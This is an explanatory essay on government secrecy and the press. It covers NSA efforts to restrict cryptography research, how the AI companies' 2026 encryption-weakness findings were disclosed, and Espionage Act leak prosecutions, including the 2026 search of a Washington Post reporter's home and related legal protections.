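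Secrecy orders that nobody protests can last for decades. At the end of fiscal year 2022, 6,057 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,784 five years earlier, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group.

### Asking nicely

Inman wanted an arrangement that researchers would accept, rather than a series of public fights. At his urging, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group on cryptography. Baum was one of its chairmen, and Davida and Hellman were members. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, the agency would explain any objections, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. The authors could then publish whatever they liked.

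Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought that even voluntary review would discourage people from entering a field that banks and computer users increasingly needed.

Some researchers did submit papers, and the NSA rarely objected. But the field was growing fast and becoming more international, and the agency could do nothing about authors who ignored the scheme or lived abroad. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood next to Hellman in 1977. Merkle's employer, Xerox, agreed not to publish it. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and the government took no action against him.

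IBM had already kept a much more important result secret for the NSA. In 1974 its researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, while designing what became the government's Data Encryption Standard. They strengthened the standard against the attack but, after talking to the NSA, did not publish it. Shamir and Eli Biham rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the story in 1994. The secrecy protected American codebreaking for about 15 years, but during that time other designers produced ciphers that the method could break because they didn't know to defend against it.

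### Source code and university research

The export rules outlasted the voluntary scheme. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him he would need an arms export license, and he sued in 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She then held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licenses and that applicants couldn't get a judge to review a refusal. Oddly, the rules let anyone export the same code printed in a book.

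That September the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never did, because in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let people post encryption source code online after notifying officials. The case ended in 2003 and, like *The Progressive*, left no binding appellate ruling on the main question. In a similar lawsuit, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not strike down the export rules.

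President Ronald Reagan had set a more general policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should use classification if it needs to keep federally funded research secret. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

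The directive offers university researchers real protection from vague demands to hold back unclassified results. It does much less for AI companies, because it covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories and excludes proprietary research. It is also only a presidential policy, and it allows restrictions that Congress puts into law.

### The findings of December 2026

Forty-nine years after Meyer's letter, AI companies began to produce cryptographic results. In July 2026, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack, found by its Claude Mythos Preview model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The model also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic published both results, neither of which affected systems in use.

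On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of the newest encryption standards. These standards are post-quantum, meaning they are designed to resist the powerful quantum computers that engineers hope to build. The main attack in the papers would need such a computer, and at the key sizes used in practice it was much slower than existing attacks. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing.

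Two days later the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's papers, as many people did at first. But the NSA's notice described discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", whereas Anthropic's papers were about the replacements for those systems.

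Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) clarified this on December 3. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The discovery concerned other algorithms, which he wouldn't name, and he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

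On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

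The NSA and two other American agencies said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA alone called the threat "significant". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* treats this as a disagreement, but also quotes a security executive, Steve Povolny, who thought the statements were about different things. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it years later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still expose a secret that must be kept until 2040.

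### Order, request or choice

There is no public sign that the government classified the companies' findings or put them under a secrecy order. The joint statement mentions no order, and the companies describe the restrictions as their own decisions. The NSA also called the companies' reports responsible disclosure, the usual term for when a researcher voluntarily warns the people affected before going public.

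The companies' earlier behavior fits this explanation. Anthropic published the July and November results, which posed no practical danger to systems in use, and withheld the result that might be dangerous. Security researchers who find flaws in web browsers normally make the same distinction without help from officials.

The NSA, however, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency wanted such work confined to small, defined teams that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had reported similar but lesser progress, and that intelligence officials feared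 China might steal the work.

It isn't clear whether the companies agreed to the pause. AFP inferred from their joint statement that they were still running tests, because they argued in it that "slowing legitimate research" won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But that argument defends research in general, and the companies could have made it while pausing one project. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had stopped.

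Some of what the government knows about the findings is probably classified. Whitehouse said that Britain had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and that questions about why the details weren't public were "for NSA". The NSA can classify its own analysis of a company's result, and any cleared employees at OpenAI or Anthropic who saw that analysis would have to keep it secret.

The companies most likely withheld their methods by choice, after close consultation with an agency that wanted them to be careful. But a request from such an agency can carry more weight than one from a colleague. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, and the companies have many other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment by informally pressuring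 booksellers, even without issuing an order. There is no evidence that anyone threatened the AI companies, and both say they support the government's call to upgrade.

### Delay or disclosure

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer, wait a few months for a repair, then publish. That works badly for a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, because no single company can repair it and millions of systems need new encryption. Under the NCSC's timetable, the most important British systems have until 2031 to upgrade and the rest have until 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The American federal deadline is 2030. If OpenAI and Anthropic published a working method now, attackers could use it for years against hospitals and utilities that can't upgrade quickly.

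Secrecy about the method also does most defenders little harm. They already know what to do, because the replacement standards exist and the agencies have told everyone to adopt them. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, argues that the rumors before Anthropic's November papers frightened people more than the papers justified, and wishes everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure.

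Other people blamed the rumors on the secrecy. Anthropic had kept the lattice papers private for weeks. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes Elliot Glazer, who called this "shameful" and said it had caused unnecessary panic. His complaint has some merit when results pose no practical danger, but it hardly applies to the December findings, because officials in two countries say the weakness is real.

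A better reason for disclosure is that it lets outsiders check the work. Cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the outside experts who assessed the November papers, asked AI companies to share which systems they had attacked, which held up and how much effort they had spent. Reports of failed attacks would be especially useful to people choosing which system to install next. Willison (2026) reprints a comment from that July by the cryptographer Matthew Green that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms.

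Someone else may also find the same weakness. Two companies found it separately within months, which suggests that a third could, in China or elsewhere. The announcement makes this more likely, since rivals now know there is something to find. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, makes the related point that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but she also won computing's highest prize for her work on the foundations of the field. The two companies cite her in their defense. She argues against slowing research and supports careful disclosure of results that threaten systems in use.

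The NSA protects American networks, but it also reads foreign communications. An unpublished weakness could help it do that, as differential cryptanalysis presumably did. The agency therefore has a reason to recommend keeping weaknesses secret for longer than network operators need, though nobody has shown that it is using the new findings to read foreign communications.

On balance, the companies were right to withhold the methods in December. The case for withholding them will weaken as systems move to the new standards, and neither the companies nor the government has given a date or a test for ending the secrecy. The 1981 scheme at least had a committee to hear disagreements. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed but "we can't give you all the details yet", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating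 threat to online security, minister insists*, and he didn't say who would decide when it could share them.

### What the law could reach

If OpenAI or Anthropic had wanted to publish, the government would have had trouble finding a law to stop them.

The Atomic Energy Act is the most powerful law available, but it covers only nuclear subjects, not a method for breaking codes or a recipe for a virus. The act doesn't specify who or what must produce Restricted Data, so if an AI model worked out an unpublished part of a warhead design on a company's own servers, the output would be Restricted Data as soon as it existed. The government could seek an injunction against anyone about to release it.

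The Invention Secrecy Act could cover a code-breaking device or a new encryption product if a company applied to patent it. A company can avoid the act by not applying, and one that has found a dangerous weakness has little reason to describe it to the Patent Office. Mathematical formulas by themselves can't be patented anyway.

Export controls can restrict more of a company's daily work. The Commerce Department's rules cover some technology for defeating encryption, and showing that technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export. Officials could therefore restrict which employees work on an unpublished attack. The rules exempt most published information, so they are a poor way to prevent publication. If officials tried to require a license for a mathematical paper, they would face the objections that the Justice Department's lawyers raised in 1978 and Judge Patel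 raised in 1996.

Ordinary classification doesn't cover what the companies' researchers discovered with private money. A company would probably fire an uncleared employee who posted the method online, and might sue, but the employee probably wouldn't have broken any secrecy law.

The government could still seek an injunction without relying on a statute, but it would have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, with evidence of direct and immediate harm. A working attack on the encryption that banks or armies use is much closer to the troopship example than a history of the Vietnam War was, and a judge as worried as Warren might well grant the order. But officials have said publicly that the threat isn't immediate, and the defense would cite those statements to oppose the injunction.

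## Leak prosecutions and the 2026 search of a reporter's home

When the government can't stop a disclosure, it can still prosecute the person responsible, usually under the Espionage Act. Congress was mainly worried about spies when it passed the act during the First World War, but wrote it broadly enough to cover an official who talks to a newspaper.

### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors mostly use three provisions in leak cases. Each carries up to 10 years in prison per count.

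| Provision | Who it covers | What they must not disclose | What they must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 793(d) | People who lawfully have the material or access to it | National defense information | Willfully pass it to someone not entitled to receive it, or keep it after an authorized official demands it back |
| Section 793(e) | People who have it without authority | National defense information | Willfully pass it to someone not entitled to receive it, or keep it instead of handing it to an authorized official |
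| Section 798 | Anyone | Classified information about codes, cryptographic systems or communications intelligence | Knowingly and willfully give it to an unauthorized person, publish it, or use it against the interests of the United States |

An analyst who leaks a report from her own project falls under section 793(d). If she leaks a report that she looked up but didn't need for her job, prosecutors can use section 793(e).

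The Espionage Act doesn't define national defense information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the term broadly to include the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness". Courts later required that the government have closely held the information. Classification isn't part of the definition, so a Secret stamp is usually good evidence in a section 793 case but isn't enough to win it. Section 798 does require the information to be classified, but prosecutors don't have to prove that its release could do any harm.

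If the defendant passed on information in conversation rather than in a document, section 793 also requires that the defendant had reason to believe the information could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, even an ally.

Section 798 would probably apply to a cleared engineer who gave a reporter the NSA's classified analysis of the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026. As written, it would also apply to the reporter's newspaper.

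None of the three provisions requires a motive to harm the country. "Willfully" means the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful, and people who have signed the SF-312 and sat through security briefings can rarely claim they didn't know. A person who leaks evidence of a crime for the public's benefit is as guilty as one who leaks out of spite. Judges usually keep the jury from hearing why a defendant leaked or what the public learned, because neither could change the verdict. Courts have also generally rejected the defense that officials classified the information improperly.

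Supporters of this approach point out that almost all leakers think they have a good reason. An official who sees part of an operation may not know what harm exposing it would do, as the majority said of Frank Snepp. A jury asked to weigh a leak's public benefit would also need to hear about its harm, and the government might have to reveal more secrets to prove that harm.

That is a reasonable argument against letting each employee decide what to publish, but it is much weaker when the leaked document shows that the government was breaking the law. The jury could then often judge the public benefit from the document itself, and the government has no legitimate interest in hiding the violation. Under current law, prosecutors can decline to bring charges because of a leaker's motive, and a judge can impose a shorter sentence, but jurors can't acquit because of it unless they ignore their instructions.

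### Samuel Morison's photographs

Samuel Loring Morison analyzed Soviet ships for US naval intelligence in Maryland and worked part-time for the British publisher of *Jane's Fighting Ships*. In 1984 he took three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction from a colleague's desk, cut off the classification markings and sent them to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, which published them. He hoped for a full-time job at *Jane's*, and said that Americans would spend more on defense if they knew what the Soviets were building.

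A jury convicted him in 1985 of theft and of violating sections 793(d) and 793(e), and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. He was the first person convicted under the Espionage Act for giving secrets to the press.

On appeal, Morison argued that Congress had meant the act for people who secretly help a foreign government, and that applying it to a journalist's source would violate the First Amendment. The Fourth Circuit rejected both arguments in *United States v. Morison* (1988). The judges noted that section 793 applies to "whoever" discloses the information to any person not entitled to receive it, and that section 794 covers spying for foreign governments and carries much heavier penalties. They saw no reason to exempt a government employee because the recipient was a journalist.

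Two of the three judges were uneasy about the effect on the press. J. Harvie Wilkinson, a former newspaper editor, wrote separately that leaks often give the public information it needs, but he thought Morison's prosecution posed little danger to that kind of reporting. James Dickson Phillips thought section 793 was too broad to apply without limits. He relied on the trial judge's instruction that the jury had to find that the photographs were closely held and that disclosing them could damage the United States or help an enemy.

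The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so *Morison* is still the leading decision on leaks to the press. It is a good precedent for prosecutors partly because Morison was an unsympathetic source. He had removed the markings, wanted a job with the recipient, and revealed no government wrongdoing. President Bill Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

### Who gets charged

Leak prosecutions were rare for most of the twentieth century. Under President Barack Obama, the Justice Department charged eight people under the Espionage Act with leaking to the press or the public, by the usual count, more than all earlier administrations combined. The department charged another eight people in Trump's first term, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026), but that total includes cases under other laws, such as that of a Senate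 aide who lied to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Under President Joe Biden, the department brought few new cases over leaks to journalists.

The increase in leak prosecutions since 2009 is probably due largely to technology that makes leakers easier to identify. Morison left a fingerprint on one of the photographs he leaked. By 2017, when the NSA contractor Reality Winner leaked a report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, investigators could see that only six people had printed it, and that she was the only one of them who had emailed the news site that received it.

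Winner pleaded guilty to leaking that one document and received 63 months in prison. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence contractor who gave reporters documents about the drone program, received 45 months in 2021, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution*. It was then the fourth-longest sentence under the act for a leak to the media. The Department of Justice reported that a CIA analyst named Rahman pleaded guilty to two counts after printing Top Secret documents in 2024 and sending them to people not entitled to see them. He received just over three years.

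Senior officials have often received lighter punishments. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave his biographer notebooks that contained the names of covert officers and notes on war strategy. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2015 and got probation and a fine. His case was less serious than Winner's in one respect, because his biographer didn't publish the secrets, but he had also lied to the FBI.

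### What Julian Assange's plea settled

Julian Assange had never held an American security clearance or promised to keep American secrets. In 2010 his organization, WikiLeaks, published hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents received from Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst. A grand jury charged Assange with 18 counts in 2019, 17 of them under the Espionage Act. Three counts were based solely on publishing documents that named people who had helped American forces.

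In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison, and he went home to Australia.

Assange's conviction shows that prosecutors are willing to use the Espionage Act against a publisher and that a judge will accept a guilty plea to such a charge. But a guilty plea creates no precedent, and no appeals court considered whether the First Amendment protected him. Assange told the judge that he thought it did, though he accepted that it would have been difficult to win that argument.

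Prosecutors also accused Assange of offering to help Manning crack a password and of recklessly exposing informants, which they said set him apart from ordinary journalists. But much of what they described was ordinary reporting, such as asking a source for documents and protecting the source's identity. A newspaper prosecuted for such reporting would probably cite *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded. The call was about a local teachers' union, so the decision may not help much with military secrets.

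### The case against Aurelio Perez-Lugones

Aurelio Perez-Lugones served in the Navy from 1982 to 2002 and then worked for government contractors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he has held a Top Secret clearance since at least 1995. He was a systems administrator in Maryland on October 31, 2025, when the Washington Post published an article that the government says contained Top Secret information from an intelligence report.

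The FBI says that on five occasions Perez-Lugones looked at classified information that then appeared in articles Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson wrote alone or with colleagues. According to the FBI's affidavit, he searched for and printed reports he had no need to see, and agents found classified reports in his lunchbox and basement. A prosecutor told a court that Perez-Lugones had admitted mishandling classified information and was upset about "recent government activity" (Reyner, 2026, *Washington Post Leaker Was Upset Over Recent Govt Activity*).

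Agents arrested him on January 8, 2026, at first only for keeping classified material at home. On January 22 a grand jury charged him with one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information and five counts of transmitting it to a reporter. The alleged leaks concerned Venezuela. The indictment includes messages in which he allegedly sent Natanson photographs of documents through an encrypted app, then told her he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*).

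Perez-Lugones pleaded not guilty, WMAR reported. He faces up to 10 years on each count, though the Department of Justice noted that actual sentences are typically shorter. If the messages are genuine, his lawyers will have trouble denying that he passed documents to a reporter. They could still argue that the documents weren't closely held national defense information, but under *Morison* they couldn't win by showing that the public had good reason to read about Venezuela.

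### How the FBI got a warrant

The FBI already had Perez-Lugones in custody and had seen messages on his phone when it decided to search Natanson's home. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Department of War had requested the search, and that leaks of classified information endanger the country and its troops when reporters publish them.

Natanson covered Trump's changes to the federal workforce. In a year, she had written or co-written more than 200 articles with help from over 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 agencies and offices. The government's warrant application cited her first-person article about her work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (2026).

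The application went to William Porter, a magistrate judge in Virginia, who worried that prosecutors were trying to identify her other sources. He rejected one draft on January 12 and another the next day, then negotiated with a prosecutor for about five hours. The warrant he signed allowed the FBI to take only records dating from October 1, 2025 onward that were received from Perez-Lugones or related to him.

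The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) lists three main reasons Porter found probable cause. Perez-Lugones had allegedly given Natanson classified information that appeared in print days later, the two had used the encrypted app Signal, and they had set their messages to delete after a day.

Agents searched the house early on January 14. They seized two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recording device and an exercise watch. Investigators told Natanson that she wasn't the focus of the investigation, and prosecutors haven't charged her or the Post. The government also subpoenaed the newspaper for much of the same information.

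The narrow warrant did little to limit what the FBI physically took, because a phone can't be divided into relevant and irrelevant parts. To find a handful of messages with one source, agents seized the contact details and notes of hundreds of others. Natanson said in a sworn statement that her sources went silent after the search and that she could no longer gather information or publish. On January 21, at the Post's request, Porter ordered the government not to look at the seized material until he had decided how to proceed.

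### The Privacy Protection Act

In 1971 police searched the offices of a student newspaper at Stanford for photographs of a demonstration. The paper sued, but the Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that the Constitution doesn't generally forbid searching a newsroom for evidence of someone else's crime. Congress responded with the Privacy Protection Act of 1980.

The act bars officials investigating a crime from searching for or seizing a journalist's "work product", such as notes and drafts, or other documents that the journalist holds in order to inform the public. Officials normally have to use a subpoena instead. The recipient can challenge a subpoena before handing anything over, whereas a search takes place before its target can object.

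The act has several exceptions. Its definitions exclude contraband and the fruits of a crime. Officials can seize some documents, though not work product, if they have reason to think that the journalist would destroy them after getting a subpoena. The act's protection also does not apply if there is probable cause to believe that the journalist committed the crime under investigation. For most crimes that consist only of possessing or receiving the material, Congress restricted this last exception, but it did not do so for crimes involving national defense information.

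The government's application to Porter didn't mention the act. He hadn't known about the act because searches of journalists are so rare, and he learned from news reports that Natanson wasn't a target. In February he wrote that the omission had "seriously undermined" his confidence in the government's disclosures. He said he might have refused the warrant and told prosecutors to use a subpoena, but he wasn't sure the act would have prevented the search. In its *Disciplinary complaint against Gordon D. Kromberg*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation asked the Virginia State Bar to discipline Kromberg, the prosecutor who applied for the warrant.

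### Who should read the reporter's files

The Post wanted everything back, but the government proposed that a "filter team" of officials outside the prosecution read the files first, remove whatever was privileged or outside the warrant, and pass on the rest.

Porter rejected both proposals on February 24. He wouldn't let the newspaper decide which files the warrant covered, because the government had a real interest in prosecuting the leak and recovering its secrets. But he also wrote that using the filter team would amount to "leaving the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge rejects DOJ request to search Washington Post reporter’s electronic devices*. The court would instead review the files itself, return everything unrelated to Perez-Lugones, and give the government the rest.

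In March the government asked a more senior judge to overrule Porter, which delayed the review further. Its lawyers argued that a judge who sifts through evidence is taking part in the police search. They also said that Porter might not recognize classified information. For example, if Natanson had emailed her editor a few lines from an unnamed source, only a classification expert might realize they came from a Top Secret report, and the judge could unwittingly return classified information to her.

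Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's order on May 4, relying partly on a 2019 Fourth Circuit decision. In that case, fewer than one percent of the files seized from a Baltimore law firm were relevant, so the court told a magistrate judge to review them. Trenga found that most of Natanson's files were also irrelevant, and that the government had no compelling need to read them if a judge could do it instead. Both sides could help Porter find the relevant material, and some of it, such as published articles and Natanson's messages with Perez-Lugones, would be easy to recognize.

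The government's concern about stray fragments of classified text was reasonable, but its own experts could help with those without reading everything else on the devices. Its failure to tell Porter about the act in January weakened its case for a filter team.

Trenga was firmer about the Privacy Protection Act than Porter had been. The government had conceded that the devices almost certainly contained protected material, but argued that it could search them anyway because the secrets on them were contraband. Trenga replied that this would nullify the act whenever a journalist's notes were stored with a leaked document. He held that the act barred the government from searching the protected files in this case. He also wrote that taking all of a reporter's unpublished work would appear to be a prior restraint, although his decision didn't depend on that point.

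The Dissenter's *Judge Fails Washington Post Reporter Who Had Devices Seized By FBI* criticizes Porter for not declaring the seizure itself unlawful. The complaint is fair as to practical effect, since the review still hadn't begun when Trenga ruled, nearly four months after the search. An investigation can scare off a reporter's sources even if the government never reads a file, and the judges could not undo that.

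Their rulings may also protect reporters less than they seem to. Trenga noted that the government hadn't claimed probable cause to believe that Natanson had committed a crime. If prosecutors in a future case make that claim under section 793(e), which covers anyone who has national defense information without authority, they could ask for the exception in the Privacy Protection Act. So the unanswered question of whether a reporter can be guilty of receiving secrets affects how easily the FBI can search a reporter's home, even if no reporter is ever tried.

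### Subpoenas to reporters

Before 2025, Justice Department rules would have made the search much harder to approve. Regulations that Attorney General Merrick Garland adopted in 2022 barred prosecutors, with narrow exceptions, from using subpoenas or warrants to obtain reporters' newsgathering records. Bondi withdrew that protection in April 2025, saying the department needed to find people who were leaking against the administration.

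Her replacement rules still describe subpoenas and search warrants against the news media as "extraordinary measures", and call for filter teams and search methods that keep investigators out of unrelated newsgathering. The main difference is that prosecutors can now pursue a reporter's records with approval from senior officials, which Garland had mostly prohibited. A reporter can't go to court to enforce either set of rules, and an attorney general can change them at any time.

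The department has used its new freedom several times. On February 9, 2026, it issued a grand jury subpoena to Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter, for testimony and two years of notes. Cole and Dave Philipps had reported in the New York Times on a failed 2019 Navy SEAL mission to plant a listening device in North Korea, during which unarmed North Koreans were killed. Cole's lawyers objected in June and later asked the court to unseal the proceedings, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* (2026). A Times spokesman called the subpoena an illegal attack. The department said it would use every available legal tool to find people who disclose national defense information.

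In July the government withdrew subpoenas that would have forced three Times reporters to testify about their sources for articles on the Qatari jet that Trump received for use as Air Force One. It acknowledged legal errors, according to *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026). The Tracker also lists secret subpoenas that month for Times reporters' phone records.

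Cole's legal position is weaker than Natanson's was. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that reporters generally have to testify before a grand jury like anyone else, though it added that officials may not use investigations simply to harass the press. The Fourth Circuit applied the same principle in 2013 to James Risen, a Times reporter whom prosecutors wanted as a witness against a former CIA officer, Jeffrey Sterling. That decision is binding in Newport News, Virginia, where prosecutors issued Cole's subpoena. Trenga could distinguish Risen's case because Natanson was resisting a search through irrelevant files, whereas prosecutors had wanted Risen's testimony about the crime itself. Prosecutors presumably want the same kind of testimony from Cole.

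Congress could change this by passing a federal shield law, which would let reporters protect their sources. The House approved one in January 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In Risen's case, the Justice Department won the right to demand his testimony but chose not to, partly because of the public criticism, and the jury convicted Sterling without Risen's testimony.

### The charges against Ian Brinksman

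On October 23, 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor. Prosecutors charged him with transmitting national defense information. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), he had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence and allegedly gave secrets to a romantic partner who publishes a Substack newsletter.

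The evidence against him appears to come largely from records of what he looked at. Investigators say that between March and October he opened five classified reports unrelated to his job, and that the journalist published at least five articles with matching information. At most six people viewed her newsletter from the government facility during that period, and he was the only one investigators identified as having seen all five reports and all five articles, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). Investigators also say that the two were in contact around the times he opened the reports.

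All of this evidence is circumstantial. A man could read his partner's articles at work without having been their source, and the edits the two allegedly exchanged in a shared document concerned an article in which investigators found nothing classified. But if the logs are accurate, a jury might find it hard to believe that he opened the five reports she wrote about by chance. The case also shows that an encrypted app does little to protect a source whose agency records every document its staff open and every website they visit.

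### The charges against James Comey

On October 5, 2026, prosecutors filed two Espionage Act charges against James Comey, the former FBI director whom Trump fired in 2017. The charges concern a New York Times article, published exactly 10 years earlier, about Yahoo's searches of customers' email for the government. Prosecutors allege that Comey thought a Reuters report on the subject was wrong and told FBI staff to discuss its accuracy with a Times reporter, and that this revealed classified information. Comey denies committing a crime. His lawyers say prosecutors investigated the matter twice during Trump's first term and declined to bring charges both times, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026).

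The first court dispute was over timing. A 1950 law gives the government 10 years to bring an indictment under section 793, but prosecutors filed a criminal information, a statement of charges that no grand jury has approved. Jack Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ’s Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, argues that the deadline has passed because the 1950 law specifically requires an indictment. According to Common Dreams' *Trump DOJ Charges Ex-FBI Chief James Comey a Third Time*, the department says that an information can substitute for an indictment and that several appeals courts have approved filing one to stop the limitations period from running.

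Judge Trevor McFadden heard arguments on October 30 and didn't rule immediately. He remarked on the department's recent trouble persuading grand juries to approve charges. A government lawyer told him that investigators had found evidence of conduct as late as April 2017, which could give prosecutors another six months, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge hears arguments over James Comey’s request*.

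Goldsmith's reading of the deadline is persuasive, since Congress used the word "indictment" and the department didn't have one. The alleged facts are also strange for a leak case, because FBI directors have some power to declassify the bureau's own information. A trial might therefore depend on what Comey was entitled to release. This was the department's third attempt to charge him in 13 months, after Trump had publicly demanded prosecutions of his opponents. A judge dismissed the first case because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful.

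The cases against Brinksman and Perez-Lugones don't have this problem. If the allegations are true, both men did what the Espionage Act has covered since *Morison*, and almost any administration might have charged them. But because the act applies to so many disclosures, a government that wants to punish someone can often find one to prosecute. High-ranking officials discuss classified matters with reporters fairly often, and prosecutors rarely charge them.

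### The Pentagon's press badges

The Pentagon has also tried to discourage reporters from seeking leaks. For decades it gave regular correspondents badges that let them walk around much of the building. In fall 2025 it told them to sign new rules. Under the rules, officials could treat a reporter as a security risk and take away the badge for encouraging employees to disclose even unclassified information without permission.

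Nearly every major news organization refused to sign, and in October their reporters handed in their badges. The department argued that the rules were common sense for a military headquarters, that nobody has a right to an office there, and that encouraging people to break the law isn't journalism. The news organizations replied that asking officials for information they haven't been told to release is most of a reporter's job.

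The New York Times sued in December. In March 2026, Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment and was too vague for reporters to know what could make them lose their badges. The department appealed to the D.C. Circuit.

The department has a good argument that it can keep people out of sensitive areas, and it could probably apply a neutral security rule to everyone. Taking away a reporter's badge because of the questions they ask is much harder to justify. A reporter who loses a badge can still call sources, so the harm is smaller than what happened to Natanson. But officials can take badges away without showing probable cause or getting a warrant.

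### The lawful channels

The government answers these criticisms by saying that people with clearances don't need to go to reporters, because they can give evidence of wrongdoing to others who are cleared to receive it, mainly inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. In this view, someone who ignores those channels has decided to overrule the elected officials responsible for the secrets.

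The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out the main whistleblowing procedure for people in the intelligence agencies. An employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee can contact the committees directly, after telling the inspector general and following the agency's instructions for contacting them securely.

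An urgent concern includes a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress about such an activity, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters." An analyst who learns that an agency is spying on Americans illegally can therefore use the procedure, but may not be able to use it to report a lawful program they think is reckless.

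A presidential directive from 2012 and later statutes bar agencies from punishing people for using these channels, including by revoking their clearances. Someone who believes an agency has retaliated can complain to its inspector general, then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies. The panel can recommend that the agency restore a job or a clearance, but the agency's head makes the final decision. The employee usually can't take the dispute to court, and *Egan* makes judges especially reluctant to reconsider a clearance.

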